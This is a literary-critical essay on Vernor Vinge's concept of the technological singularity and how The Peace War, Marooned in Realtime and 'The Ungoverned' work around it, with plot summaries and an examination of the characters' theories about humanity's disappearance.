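# Vernor Vinge's The Peace War and Marooned in Realtime, and the singularity they leave out

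## What did Vinge mean by a singularity before he wrote the novels?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. He published his first stories in the mid-1960s and wrote slowly, because for most of his career he wrote during summers and Christmas breaks. He was also the first to popularize the idea of a technological Singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and the future becomes unintelligible to ordinary humans.

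Two of his novels depend on that idea but never show the event. *The Peace War* was serialized in the magazine *Analog* from May to August 1984, and Bluejay Books published it the same year. Its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime*, was serialized in *Analog* from May to August 1986 and also published by Bluejay that year. Both novels feature the bobble, a mirrored sphere inside which no time passes. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor* records that Doubleday published them in one volume, *Across Realtime*, in 1986, and that a 1991 Baen edition added "The Ungoverned", a shorter story from the same series. Both were finalists for the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. *The Peace War* lost to William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and *Marooned in Realtime* lost to Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead*. *Marooned in Realtime* won the 1987 Prometheus Award, a prize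 for libertarian science fiction.

By 1984 Vinge had been working toward the idea of a singularity for about twenty years. Most of what we know about those years comes from his own recollections long afterwards, but they are consistent with a story he published in 1966 and a magazine column from 1983.

### A chimpanzee, and a story nobody could write

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls explaining the plot at length to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, an earlier experimental subject. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story and planned to write the "important" one, with the human hero, after the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee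 story and published it in March 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!".

The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret complex under Michigan, and his brain works in partnership with an advanced optical computer some distance away. The researchers connected the computer to the government's central archive to program it, and apparently never disconnected it. Over six weeks Norman draws out almost 10^15 bits, everything the United States has on file, including its secrets. Then he runs away, terrified of the penalties for knowing it. In under six hours he escapes from the most secure post in the country, eludes a large armed force and deduces the existence of a Soviet spy ring that the army had missed. His escape fails when he strays too far from his computer and his mind breaks down.

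In the last pages, General Pederson, who commands the complex, tells the inventor he will do everything he can to keep the technique away from human beings, because nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter. They caught the chimpanzee more or less by luck, and it was only the test animal. Then an aide calls to say that the Soviets have wired a dog into a computer in caves under the Urals, and that one of their leaders intends to go next. Pederson decides that no invention can really be suppressed, and that he had better do it first. The story ends as he reflects that the world will soon be "unimaginably different". It had to stop about there, since the next scene would have needed a superhuman in it.

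Vinge never wrote the important sequel. He did once try something similar, and Campbell turned it down in a letter that opened: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge gives no date for the letter, but Campbell died in 1971, so it came at least a decade before Vinge had a word for the difficulty. The moral Vinge took from it was practical. A writer should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children, or in disguise. (He adds a further option that Campbell never mentioned, which is to wait until the superman is senile.)

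In the quoted lines, Campbell objects only that an author cannot write the thoughts of a character far more intelligent than the author. The Singularity requires extending this claim from one mind to a whole history. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay on these early works, explains that if people cannot understand one such mind, they cannot understand a society built by such minds either.

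Vinge's fiction took a while to reach the idea of a singularity. The heroine of his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), is a misfit on a primitive planet because of her unprecedented intelligence. "True Names" (1981), the novella that made his reputation, describes hackers who meet under assumed identities in a shared virtual world and guard their real names from one another and from the National Security Agency. They end up fighting a malign artificial intelligence for control of a global computer network. According to Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, a friend of Vinge's read it when it was new and called it "too far out", then reread it four years later and found it too conventional. People remember the novella for its network, but it also has characters whose intelligence grows with the computing power they command. In both books, people of extraordinary intelligence conquer their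 world or threaten to. The danger still comes from a few individuals whose aims the reader can understand.

### The panel and the column

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. The panel also included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. Decades later, in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, but that if intelligence went past the human level, what happened afterwards would be "fundamentally unintelligible".

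That is a stronger claim than saying the future is hard to predict. Past inventions had consequences nobody foresaw, yet people could understand them once they arrived. In Vinge's illustration, Mark Twain could travel to the twenty-first century by time machine and be up to speed in a day or two, but no amount of explaining would help a goldfish understand it. Vinge expected humans after the Singularity to be in the goldfish's position because, as he told the magazine *Locus* in 2001, "the creative impetus would not be from us".

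Vinge thought the likeness to a black hole probably struck him while he was talking on the panel. He published the comparison in January 1983, in an opinion column of about 900 words for the popular science magazine *Omni*. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* lists the column as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

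Vinge's metaphor combines two ideas. The first is that models break down. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful results, and theory predicts one at the centre of a black hole. The second, which Vinge described in the Lightspeed interview, is that an outside observer can get only a few types of information out of a black hole. Strictly speaking, this limit has more to do with the horizon around the hole than with the point at its centre, but it matters more to the metaphor, because Vinge was making a claim about what people living before the singularity can know. His claim doesn't require progress to become infinite, or life after the singularity to make no sense to those living it.

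A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics accepted everything about the Singularity except its unintelligibility. He said this would not trouble anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge more or less agreed. One route to the Singularity is intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence by linking people to computers or altering their biology, rather than building a separate artificial mind. The new world would be unintelligible only to people who had not been amplified, so its unintelligibility depends on the observer's level of intelligence.

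Vinge discussed the Singularity publicly before *Marooned in Realtime*, though readers often trace the idea to that novel. The novel began its run in *Analog* in May 1986, more than three years after the column and about four years after the panel. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* nearly traces the idea to the novel too, describing it as the outcome of the book's second goal, but later cites the *Omni* piece. People probably remember meeting the idea in the novel because it gets far more room there than in the 900-word column.

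### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge was also not the first to use the word about history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing and game theory, the year after von Neumann's death. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster, apparently towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrases this in one sentence before turning to his friend's sense of humour, so the passage offers little basis for a theory.

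Vinge discusses the passage in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he writes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, only faster. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The Mark Twain test separates the two ideas quite well. Ordinary inventions arriving very fast might overwhelm Twain for a while, but somebody could explain the resulting world to him, whereas he couldn't understand an explanation of the world after Vinge's singularity.

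People mixed the two senses almost at once. The Historical Dictionary quotes a 1989 story from *Analog*, Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction". A character in it credits the Singularity to Vinge, garbling his name, but defines it in von Neumann's sense, as a time when change comes too fast for people to keep up.

The statistician I. J. Good came much nearer in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell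 them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

Good gives the same cause as Vinge and supplies a mechanism that the quoted part of the *Omni* column lacks. Vinge acknowledged this but complained that Good had not pursued the idea's most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is mostly fair, though Good did briefly recognize that people might not understand these machines. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

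Good based the paper partly on a talk he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962, the same year Vinge was thinking up his chimpanzee. Vinge seems to have found the paper only later. In 2001 he wrote that his outlook in the 1960s had been a product of ideas that Good and others had already spread, and he told Lightspeed that the term "singularity" was the only thing he had said on the 1982 panel that made a special difference. He was being a little modest, because he combined von Neumann's break in history with Good's runaway intelligence and made the failure of understanding the defining feature. He seems to have got there by trying to work out how to write his next story, a problem that neither of the others had.

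### What this did to a novelist

Vinge wrote hard science fiction, in which the author tries to keep the technology consistent with known science and to extrapolate it honestly. He also loved stories on a grand scale, with interstellar empires. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke for *Strange Horizons*, he said that these two tastes conflict. If greater-than-human minds are coming soon, they will arrive long before anyone builds an empire among the stars, or even among the planets. An honest story about such an empire would therefore be about posthumans, and, as he put it, "the present-day audience and I are not post-human". The author cannot work out what such beings would do, and readers could not follow it even if the author could. In the 1993 essay, Vinge describes science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future".

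Vinge told Blaschke that the Singularity "may not happen at all". If superhuman intelligence turns out to be impossible, or a thousand years off, the wall goes away and writers can write about future empires again. But Vinge thought the Singularity likely, and a writer who thinks so cannot in good conscience leave it out of a story set in the twenty-third century without giving a reason.

So a writer needs a reason why the future can still be described, and Vinge gave Blaschke two. One is an enormous disaster that knocks civilisation down to a lower level of technology, leaving a mixture of old and new. He had already written in the *Omni* column that to set a story more than a century ahead, "one needs a nuclear war in between". The other is the device behind his later space operas, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), which divide the galaxy into Zones with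 different physical limits on thought. Near the core, no intelligence can exist. In the region that includes Earth, machines never get past a modest intelligence and nothing travels faster than light. Farther out the limits loosen, and at the far edge minds become godlike. Vinge called this "a magical assumption". It let him include human-sized characters and starships alongside godlike minds.

Other writers handled the problem of writing about a singularity differently, and SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists many of their approaches. Some let an animal or an unaltered human watch from outside, and some end the book just before the takeoff. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, thinking machines have been banned since a past revolt. Charles Stross tried to narrate the singularity itself, decade by decade, in *Accelerando* (2005). Vinge thought this was probably the most courageous attempt anyone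 had made, and noted that even Stross no longer seriously claimed accuracy by the time the story reached the 2070s.

Vinge told Lightspeed that survivors of a collapse would recover surprisingly fast, because they would know what was possible and would have ruined cities to mine. He had come to agree with the novelist David Weber that parts of the Earth could regain nineteenth-century technology within a lifetime. A story that needs to hold back progress for long therefore needs more than a catastrophe, and *The Peace War* adds a world government that suppresses technology afterwards. *Marooned in Realtime* instead has its characters miss the disappearance of the rest of humanity, because they are inside their bobbles with time stopped. They come out to an empty planet and have to guess what happened.

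## What happens in The Peace War, and why has its world had no singularity?

*The Peace War* opens in 1997 aboard a US Air Force spacecraft returning from a hastily arranged spying mission. In *Der Friedenskrieg*, the novel's German edition, Vinge (2019) tells the scene through Captain Allison Parker, the reconnaissance specialist on board. Detectors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had indicated detonations, and generals and politicians had concluded that the Soviets were planning something. Parker found no preparations for an attack.

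Parker also scanned Livermore on her own initiative. Paul Hoehler, a shy and very clever researcher she has been dating, works there and believes his superiors are hiding something. She found a reactor missing from the official lists and, near it, underground spheres that her instruments couldn't penetrate. She is still thinking about this when time stops for her, as the craft passes about ninety kilometres east of the laboratory.

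The spheres were bobbles, made by a machine called the bobbler that Hoehler had invented. The laboratory's administrators turned it into a weapon and enclosed military bases, missiles, governments and some whole cities. The war was short, because the armies that remained had lost their commanders and most of their weapons. The administrators then named themselves the Peace Authority and ruled the world. Parker, who was carrying evidence against them, was the first of their opponents to disappear into a bobble, according to Tropedia's *Across Realtime*, a fan-written guide to the series.

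Plagues then killed billions and left many survivors sterile. In the early chapters, a sheriff's deputy, Miguel Rosas, remembers his twin sisters, who were always ill, never looked older than ten and died before they were twenty. Vinge writes that Rosas knows who created their illness but never speaks of it, and the passage gives no name. BigEnk (2025), in *The Peace War*, a reader's review of the whole book, says that either the Authority or a rebel group of biochemical engineers released the plague. The plague was therefore man-made, but the evidence doesn't establish that the Authority was responsible.

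### The thief, the wizard and the spy

By 2048 a county of seven thousand people counts as thriving, and two-thirds of the population is over fifty. Southern California belongs to a feudal state called Aztlán. Farther north, around Santa Ynez, there is hardly any government. People travel by horse and cart while the Authority's diesel freighters drive past on the old Highway 101. They also buy holographic displays from the Tinkers, the technicians who keep advancing small-scale electronics.

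The best of the Tinkers is an old man called Paul Naismith, whose real name is Hoehler. At a market he watches a ragged boy play Celest, a game of steering a rocket between moving planets. The boy has ten seconds and too little fuel for a direct route. He burns nine-tenths of it firing the rocket towards the sun, swings round the sun and then past a second planet, and lands with the tank almost empty. The boy does this without the computer that serious players use. Naismith remarks that Isaac Newton did little more when he derived elliptical orbits from the inverse-square law.

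The boy is Wili Wáchendon, a runaway from Los Angeles who looks about ten and is probably fifteen. He stabs Rosas while trying to get away. Other Tinkers have been begging Naismith for years to train a successor, and he takes Wili on as an apprentice despite the stabbing. That night, Wili plans to rob the house within the week.

Vinge then jumps ahead to Parker. No time has passed for her. She hears metal tearing and sees trees through cracks in the hull. A large tree has come down roots first on the nose of the craft and crushed the commander, Fred Torres, to death. Parker and the pilot, Angus Quiller, climb out of a burning crater. The sphere around their ship had evidently fallen to earth and lain there long enough for a forest to grow over it, and when it burst, the trees fell in.

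Parker reaches the rebels and spends the rest of the story in hiding. The man she was dating what was, for her, a few weeks ago is now very old. While she was gone, he gave his house's artificial intelligence her face and voice.

Hamilton Avery heads the Authority. Tropedia classes him as a well-intentioned extremist because he believes he is keeping the peace. Regional directors serve under him, one for Africa and Europe and another for Asia. A Goodreads reviewer noticed hints that an earlier Avery had been more of a dictator, so Hamilton seems to have inherited a softer version of the job. The Authority's most dangerous agent is Della Lu, a young and ambitious officer. Much of the middle of the book follows her blackmail of Rosas, who has betrayed the Tinkers and has to help her infiltrate them. They also become lovers. When Wili realises that Rosas is a traitor and says so, people laugh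 at him. The Goodreads reviewer found the episode infuriating because Rosas and Wili have so many chances to get rid of Lu.

Meanwhile, Naismith and Wili build their own bobbler, which needs little power. Wili also breaks into the Authority's surveillance system and makes its satellites send back false information. Under that cover, the Tinkers attack, aiming to put a bobble around the generators that power the Authority's great bobbler, which would leave the weapon intact but useless. Lu turns on the Authority. The blogger stoutfellow, writing in 2005 about betrayal in Vinge's fiction, says her treachery saves many lives. The Peace Authority collapses.

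Stoutfellow finds that in one Vinge story after another, the good outcome depends on a particular person being in the right place and choosing the right side, and this bothers him a little. In *The Peace War* that person is an officer of the regime.

### How a bobble works

For fifty years, everyone in the novel misunderstands the weapon used to rule them. The weapon, called a bobbler, encloses a distant target in a perfect sphere with a flawless mirror surface that nothing anyone tries can break. The sphere around Vandenberg Air Force Base, on the Californian coast, shows above ground as a dome at least twenty kilometres across. It reflects enough sunlight that farmers plan their fields around the reflection, and the market nearby sells local bananas and cocoa.

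Switzer (2014) quotes a passage from *The Peace War* that gives the accepted theory of bobbles. According to this theory, they are less force fields than "partitions, separating the in- and outside of their surfaces into distinct universes", and only gravity gets through. People thought the partition was permanent, so they assumed that anyone inside had run out of air and died. The passage gives the example of a nuclear missile that the Authority enclosed over the Arctic. Its bobble came down near Tucson, the missile's target, and the warhead supposedly went off in the other universe without harming anyone.

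Couchtomoon (2015), in *Bobble Warfare*, complains that a whole society accepts these assumptions on very little evidence, and that readers will think of better ones early on. This is a fair criticism of the scientists of those fifty years, but the theory was hard to test. A bobble's mirrored surface lets nothing out, so it looks the same whether the people inside are dead or stopped in time, and no bobble had ever opened.

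Then some bobbles burst, and the people inside were alive. Time stops inside a bobble, so Parker's crew had not used up their air. The first generation of bobbles lasted roughly fifty years. The theory about Tucson is also wrong. The warhead in that bobble has not exploded, and it will be as dangerous when the bobble bursts as it was when the Authority caught it.

This seriously threatens the Authority, which thought it had killed its enemies but had only delayed their return. The soldiers and officials it trapped in 1997, who will presumably be furious, are all due back at about the same time and will be no older than when they left.

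Naismith's improvements then give bobbles new uses. The Authority's machine needs an enormous power supply and cannot make a bobble smaller than a house, and its operators cannot control when the bobble will burst. Naismith's machines can make bobbles of any size and set how long each one lasts. Stevenson, reviewing both novels together, gives the eventual range as milliseconds to millennia. People who can choose the duration can use a bobble as armour, because nothing outside can hurt the contents until it bursts. They can also use it to travel into the future. Parker did this by accident, crossing from 1997 to 2048 in what felt like no time. With the new machines, anyone can do it on purpose, and Kirkus Reviews, in its 1986 review of the sequel, describes the procedure as simply climbing inside. A bobble can stop time for its contents but not reverse it, so travellers can never go back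 to what they missed.

### What the Authority bans

Accounts of the Authority's prohibitions differ. BigEnk says it outlaws technological research and manufacture of any kind. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1984 review, says the ban covers high-energy devices and biological research. A reader called kundor, writing about the omnibus edition, lists power generation, vehicles and governments as banned.

The narrower versions fit the opening chapters better. The Tinkers sell electronics at a busy market beside the highway that the Authority's freighters use, and the local sheriff is proudest of a communications room that depends on Naismith's video compression methods. A police state that meant to stop all invention would be unlikely to overlook either.

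Vinge's early chapters don't explain why the Authority tolerates small processors, but its reasoning isn't hard to reconstruct. The Authority's power rests on being the only owner of a bobbler, and the only kind it knows how to build needs gigajoules of energy. Parker found the secret project at Livermore by spotting its reactor. If every rival bobbler needs a reactor too, the Authority can prevent one by controlling energy, without searching farmhouses for computer chips. Biology is the other obvious danger in a world emptied by a man-made plague. But a small processor uses almost no power, leaves no trace that a satellite could find and can't make anyone ill.

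This was a bad mistake, because talented people who could not have engines put their effort into electronics and algorithms. By 2048 the Tinkers are ahead of their rulers in exactly the skills needed to blind a surveillance network. Naismith's low-power bobbler completes their advantage, since the Authority has been looking for reactors and he doesn't need one.

People are also starting to join with their computers. Chess and Celest are "symbiotic" games, which a person plays together with a processor, and Rosas has never seen anyone attempt the hardest version of Celest without one. Naismith wears a hearing aid that filters out his own heartbeat and lets him eavesdrop through a wall. Wili goes much further. According to Switzer, the boy learns to integrate his mind with machines, which gives the rebels a chance against a stronger enemy.

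Wili's link to his machines is intelligence amplification, which Vinge also gave his chimpanzee in 1966, and its effect is limited to about the same level. Wili is a genius who becomes far more capable when connected, but readers can still follow what he wants and why. SF Encyclopedia calls the device a bit familiar and criticizes Vinge for again using heroes with seemingly paranormal powers.

### Was the singularity only postponed?

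*The Peace War* can be read as an account of a singularity that should have happened but that war, plague and prohibition prevented. Much of this reading is inference, because the opening chapters describe a ruined world with clever gadgets, where nobody talks about superhuman minds or wonders why none have appeared. Kundor says that the stories never deal with the Singularity directly but present it as an apparently inevitable result of advanced civilisation. Kundor is describing the whole omnibus, though, and the sequel supports that judgement most strongly.

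The best evidence from outside the novel is Vinge's rule, in his *Omni* column, that a story set far in the future needs a nuclear war first. *The Peace War* is set only 64 years after its publication and has a different kind of war, but the device is recognisably the same.

The text also offers some support, though it points to the deaths more than to the bans. The bans never covered computing, the technology that matters most for a singularity in Vinge's sense, but the Tinkers have too few people. Rosas tells the sheriff that central California would slip backwards if Naismith died without an apprentice, and that Tinkers as far away as Oregon and Georgia are frantic about it. In a world of billions, no single old man could matter so much to the progress of computing.

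The dates also suggest that the population's need for generations to recover delayed the singularity more than the bans did. The Authority falls about fifty years after it took power, and the sequel puts humanity's disappearance in the 23rd century, at least 150 years after that fall. Vinge expected a singularity soon after 1983, so if the bans alone had been preventing one, it should have come much sooner after they ended.

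So it is reasonable to say that the Authority postponed the singularity, though not intentionally. Avery and his colleagues want to keep their monopoly and prevent wars. They have no policy on machine intelligence, and may even have hastened it by pushing inventive people towards computers.

### "The Ungoverned"

The novel's ending annoyed some of its keenest readers because, after three hundred pages of rebellion against a world government, Parker says she hopes to bring back something like the twentieth-century United States. Vinge apologised in *Vinge explains The Peace War ending* (1987), a note for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society. He pointed out that Parker had been an Air Force officer until a few weeks earlier and had seen almost nothing of the societies she was judging. To someone like her, he explained, a society with no state seemed as unstable as democracy would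 have seemed to a thirteenth-century Norman. He had meant to lay out her arguments "and then step on them", but had left the rebuttal for another story.

That story is "The Ungoverned", which appeared in the anthology *Far Frontiers III* in 1985. Some decades after the Authority's fall, the Republic of New Mexico invades Kansas, which has no government. People there pay competing companies for police protection and sign up to private legal codes, much as four thousand customers already did with the sheriff of Santa Ynez. When the local police ask for an army, they get one man, Wil Brierson, an investigator for one of the companies and later the detective of *Marooned in Realtime*. According to Grossberg, in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society*, part of the comedy is that an insurance business has a financial interest in keeping the damage down. The invaders also fail to allow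 for individual Kansans. TV Tropes' *The Ungoverned* describes a farmer named Jake Schwartz who has spent three years stockpiling weapons, including illegal nuclear ones, and neighbours who fire bobblers on rockets into the sky to break up tornadoes. The rockets also work fairly well as guided missiles. Vinge admitted that the story might be too polemical, and it does rather favour the stateless side by giving it such good equipment. The farmers' use of bobblers also shows how ordinary the Authority's secret weapon has become.

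## What happens in Marooned in Realtime, and where did humanity go?

Wil Brierson, the detective from "The Ungoverned", was closing in on an embezzler in 2100 when one of his three suspects trapped him in a bobble. By the time it burst, his wife, his children and everyone else on Earth had gone. The novel (Vinge, 1986; Spanish translation, *Naufragio en el tiempo real*) begins fifty million years later, with Brierson living beside an inland sea among fewer than two hundred people. Australia has run into Indonesia and pushed up a mountain range, the day has lengthened to just over twenty-five hours, and monkeys fish in the surf.

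Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple from the end of the 22nd century, have gathered these people. They are high-techs, survivors who entered their bobbles late and brought far more advanced robots, weapons and medicine than the low-techs, who left earlier. The Korolevs have spent the fifty million years skipping forward in time and collecting stragglers, and they want one more group before they found a permanent settlement. That group is about a hundred members of the Peace Authority, who bobbled themselves in 2048, planning to resume their war fifty years later. They badly overshot, and continental drift has since carried their bobble forty kilometres down, to the edge of the molten rock. The Korolevs set off a long series of hundred-megaton bombs above it until it floats to the surface. With its occupants, the colony will number about three hundred.

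Marta explains to Brierson why the colonists must hurry. The high-techs cannot replace their best robots, which would last for centuries if they served only their owners but less than one century if they served everybody. Before the robots fail, the colonists must have many children and rebuild industry to roughly the level of the 20th or 21st century. Otherwise they will be too few and too primitive to survive. A rival high-tech family, the Robinsons, instead wants to take everyone on a tour to the end of the universe, stopping for about a month in every million years. Marta leaves the Robinsons' party in a rage over this, talks to Brierson in the garden and sets off for home.

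### Who left Marta outside?

That night the Korolevs' machines bobble the whole settlement. The plan is to check the Authority's bobble every three months and jump again if it hasn't burst. But somebody has tampered with the schedule. The first jump lasts a hundred years, and Marta's name is missing from the list of passengers. Della Lu, who helps Brierson investigate, later tells him that the killer chose this indirect method because the Korolevs' defences would have stopped a direct attack, but neither a longer jump nor a missing passenger looked deadly by itself.

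Marta comes up the path and sees her own reflection where her front steps should be. Half of her robot bodyguard lies at the edge of the bobble, which has sliced it in two. She builds a sign asking for help, with letters three metres high, and sits beside it on the ninetieth day, when the bobble should open, but it stays closed. Eventually she travels 2,500 kilometres around the sea to the Authority's bobble, where over decades she builds a line of markers visible from space. She survives alone for forty years. A satellite detects the markers and sends down a lander, which arrives a few years too late to save her.

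She has also written a diary of about two million words, at first in berry juice on bark, and stored it under piles of stones along her route. She wrote it as letters to Yelén. In one of the last, she asks Yelén not to waste her life on the murder and to give the case to the low-tech policeman, whose name she has forgotten. Brierson, the policeman, had been half in love with her and takes this badly.

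It is debatable whether Marta was murdered. Michael Schiffer, commenting on Walton's *Murder in deep time* (2009), thinks the crime is closer to kidnapping, since she lived to a reasonable age. But many legal codes in Brierson's own century treated bobbling a victim for more than a hundred years as homicide.

Yelén spends a century alone retracing Marta's steps, then leaves the case to Brierson and Lu. Lu is the officer who turned on the Peace Authority in the first novel. We now learn that her decisive act was to bobble the Authority's command post at Livermore with herself inside. She came out in 2100, married Miguel Rosas and explored the outer solar system with him until he died on an expedition. In 2202 she left for another star, came back twelve centuries later to an empty Earth, and kept travelling. She has lived for about nine thousand years, mostly alone, and has to relearn how to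 smile. Lu inspects the suspects' machines while Brierson talks to them face to face. Only a high-tech could have committed the crime, so there are very few suspects, and Brierson keeps Yelén among them.

When Brierson lets the murderer think the case is nearly solved, the murderer attacks. He has secretly taken over every high-tech's systems except Lu's, and he turns them all on her. Lu wins, but about half of the remaining human race dies and much of the irreplaceable equipment is lost. The murderer is Juan Chanson, an archaeologist who has spent centuries arguing that aliens exterminated humanity. The diary proves to be what Walton calls the key to the question, though Yelén and Lu had both searched it without finding a culprit. Yelén punishes Chanson by doing to him what he did to his victim, leaving him alone in realtime.

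Brierson exposes a second criminal. Philippe Genet, a building contractor with no public record before 2160, is really Christian Gerrault, who governed Africa and Europe for the Peace Authority. He has sabotaged the Korolevs' medical equipment and the bank of fertilised eggs they meant to use to repopulate the world, while keeping a hidden bank of his own, presumably to make the colony depend on him. He has to flee for his life, and Brierson gets the hidden bank, which gives the colony a future.

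Kirkus Reviews called *Marooned in Realtime* "a marvelous extrapolative tale". Publishers Weekly wrote that "as a mystery, this is a bust" and called most of its characters stick figures, but preferred some of the sidelights.

### What the survivors think happened

The larger mystery is where everybody else went. Rohan Dasgupta and his brother had bobbled themselves to let their investments grow. They came out in 2465, about two centuries after the disappearance, and found New Delhi in ruins. People who emerged elsewhere also found ruins. Those who had brought no equipment soon died or lived out a few miserable years. Travellers who could bobble themselves again went further forward, hoping that civilisation had revived, and watched the forests cover what was left.

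The travellers have little evidence to work with. People in the 23rd century kept their knowledge in databases that became unreadable within decades, and Chanson complains that he has less information about that century than about the Maya. He has interviewed every traveller he could find who was alive in the third millennium. His physical evidence is that Los Angeles became a crater a kilometre wide and Beijing a large lake, and he says that the right instruments can still detect the explosions. He also has some reconstructed graffiti that he believes describe an invasion, and a punched vanadium tape that another traveller found on Charon, Pluto's moon. He concludes that attackers from outside struck people who could not defend themselves. Dasgupta objects that he saw no sign of bombs or lasers in Delhi, and Chanson replies that Dasgupta saw only a tiny part of what happened.

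An ordinary human war would explain the craters just as well, and some survivors believe there was one, but nobody argues for it at length. Chanson mentions the theory mainly to dismiss it as the kind of thing that worried people in the 20th century.

Monica Raines, an artist who has spent fifty million years painting wildlife, thinks civilisation ruined itself. She points to the Korolevs' mines west of the sea, which run for dozens of kilometres. By the late 22nd century, she says, a single person needed resources on that scale. Brierson suggests that industry could have moved to the asteroids. Raines answers that demand was growing exponentially, so moving into space would have helped for a few decades at most. She would bet that there wasn't even a war, and that civilisation collapsed because it couldn't meet its own demand for resources.

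The fourth explanation is that people became something more than human and left. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* attributes this view to Lu and another high-tech, Tunç Blumenthal. Yelén says that Marta, too, foresaw while still in civilisation that technology and people were heading for a kind of singularity in the 23rd century, and planned the rescue of stranded travellers accordingly. The survivors' disagreement extends to what they call the event. Chanson and Raines call it the Extinction, while Lu, Yelén and the Robinsons' daughter Tammy call it the Singularity.

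### The argument for a singularity

Raulerson (2013) quotes the main statement of the case in the *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a study of technology and recent science fiction. The statement begins with the claim that for two thousand years, "almost every measure of progress showed exponential growth". By the 19th century people could see this and began to extrapolate. They predicted vehicles travelling faster than sound by the middle of the 20th century and men on the moon soon after. These predictions looked absurd, but both came true and progress continued.

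By 2200 people could raise human intelligence, which produces all other progress. The speaker guesses that by about 2250 they could have achieved any goal that could be stated clearly and without contradiction. Fifty years later, people would still have had goals and worked towards them, but nobody from an earlier time could have understood them. The speaker therefore finds it absurd to call the event an extinction, and calls it a singularity because past that point "extrapolation breaks down" and the models needed to replace it are too hard for ordinary humans to grasp.

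The dates don't quite fit. If Dasgupta is right, people disappeared around 2265, some decades before their goals should have become incomprehensible. But the speaker offers the dates only as guesses, and an accelerating process could easily have reached that point sooner.

The novel gives better support to the claim about intelligence. High-techs wear headbands that connect their minds directly to computers. Marta loses hers when the bobble closes, and writes in her diary that without a processor and databases she is an invalid and her mind is slow. She finds it hard to imagine that people once spent their whole lives in such a lobotomised state, which is the normal state of Brierson and the reader. In the 3:AM Magazine interview *time will tell*, Vinge named *Marooned in Realtime* as one of his two stories about intelligence amplification. The diary describes losing that amplification, as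 a slightly amplified person learns to live as an ordinary one.

The survivors' equipment is also evidence of acceleration, because each brought the technology of the year they left. Brierson left in 2100, and even with modern robots to help him, he cannot follow how the killer got through the Korolevs' security. Raines left in 2195, and Lu is sure she can find anything Raines has hidden, because her own automation is seven years newer. The Korolevs gave the Robinsons designs for factories that did not exist when the Robinsons left. Yelén's systems are only a year older than Lu's, and the gap between them is smaller. Lu admires Yelén's work, though Lu's systems are the only ones the murderer fails to capture.

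A reader commenting on Walton's essay remembers an even smaller gap, but admits the details may be wrong. One couple spent their life savings on the best survival equipment available before entering a bobble. Another couple left a few months later with gear they had picked up for a weekend's camping, which was far better. The first couple hated them for it.

These comparisons show that equipment was improving very quickly, though they are imperfect. Raines deliberately packed very little, for instance, and Lu equipped herself for deep space. They are weaker evidence that people were becoming incomprehensible. Lu and Yelén can explain their machines to Brierson well enough for him to ask good questions, and they want things he recognises, such as revenge and company. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* gives the best example of people becoming harder to understand. Early in the 23rd century,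 one group of somewhat amplified humans has worked out how to distil antimatter directly from the sun. People who left just two years later, and were slightly more intelligent, find such projects boring, though they could presumably have done the same work. After a few more changes like that, Brierson would have no idea what anyone was trying to do.

### Does the conclusion follow?

In Raulerson's reading, Vinge considers and dismisses each rival theory, leaving "only one possible explanation", that humans must have moved to a higher form of existence. But this argument works only if the list of theories is complete and each rival is dismissed for good reason, and both conditions are doubtful.

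The list leaves out disease. Brierson worries that Raines might attack the colony with a virus, and Lu agrees that a well-designed one could evade everybody's medical protection and infect the whole population before anyone showed symptoms. Even bobbling the area would not stop it. She says this about a colony with 22nd-century medicine, in a world where man-made plagues have already killed billions. Such a virus could have emptied Delhi without damaging the buildings. It would have had to reach people living in space too, and it wouldn't explain the craters, but it is at least as plausible as Chanson's invaders.

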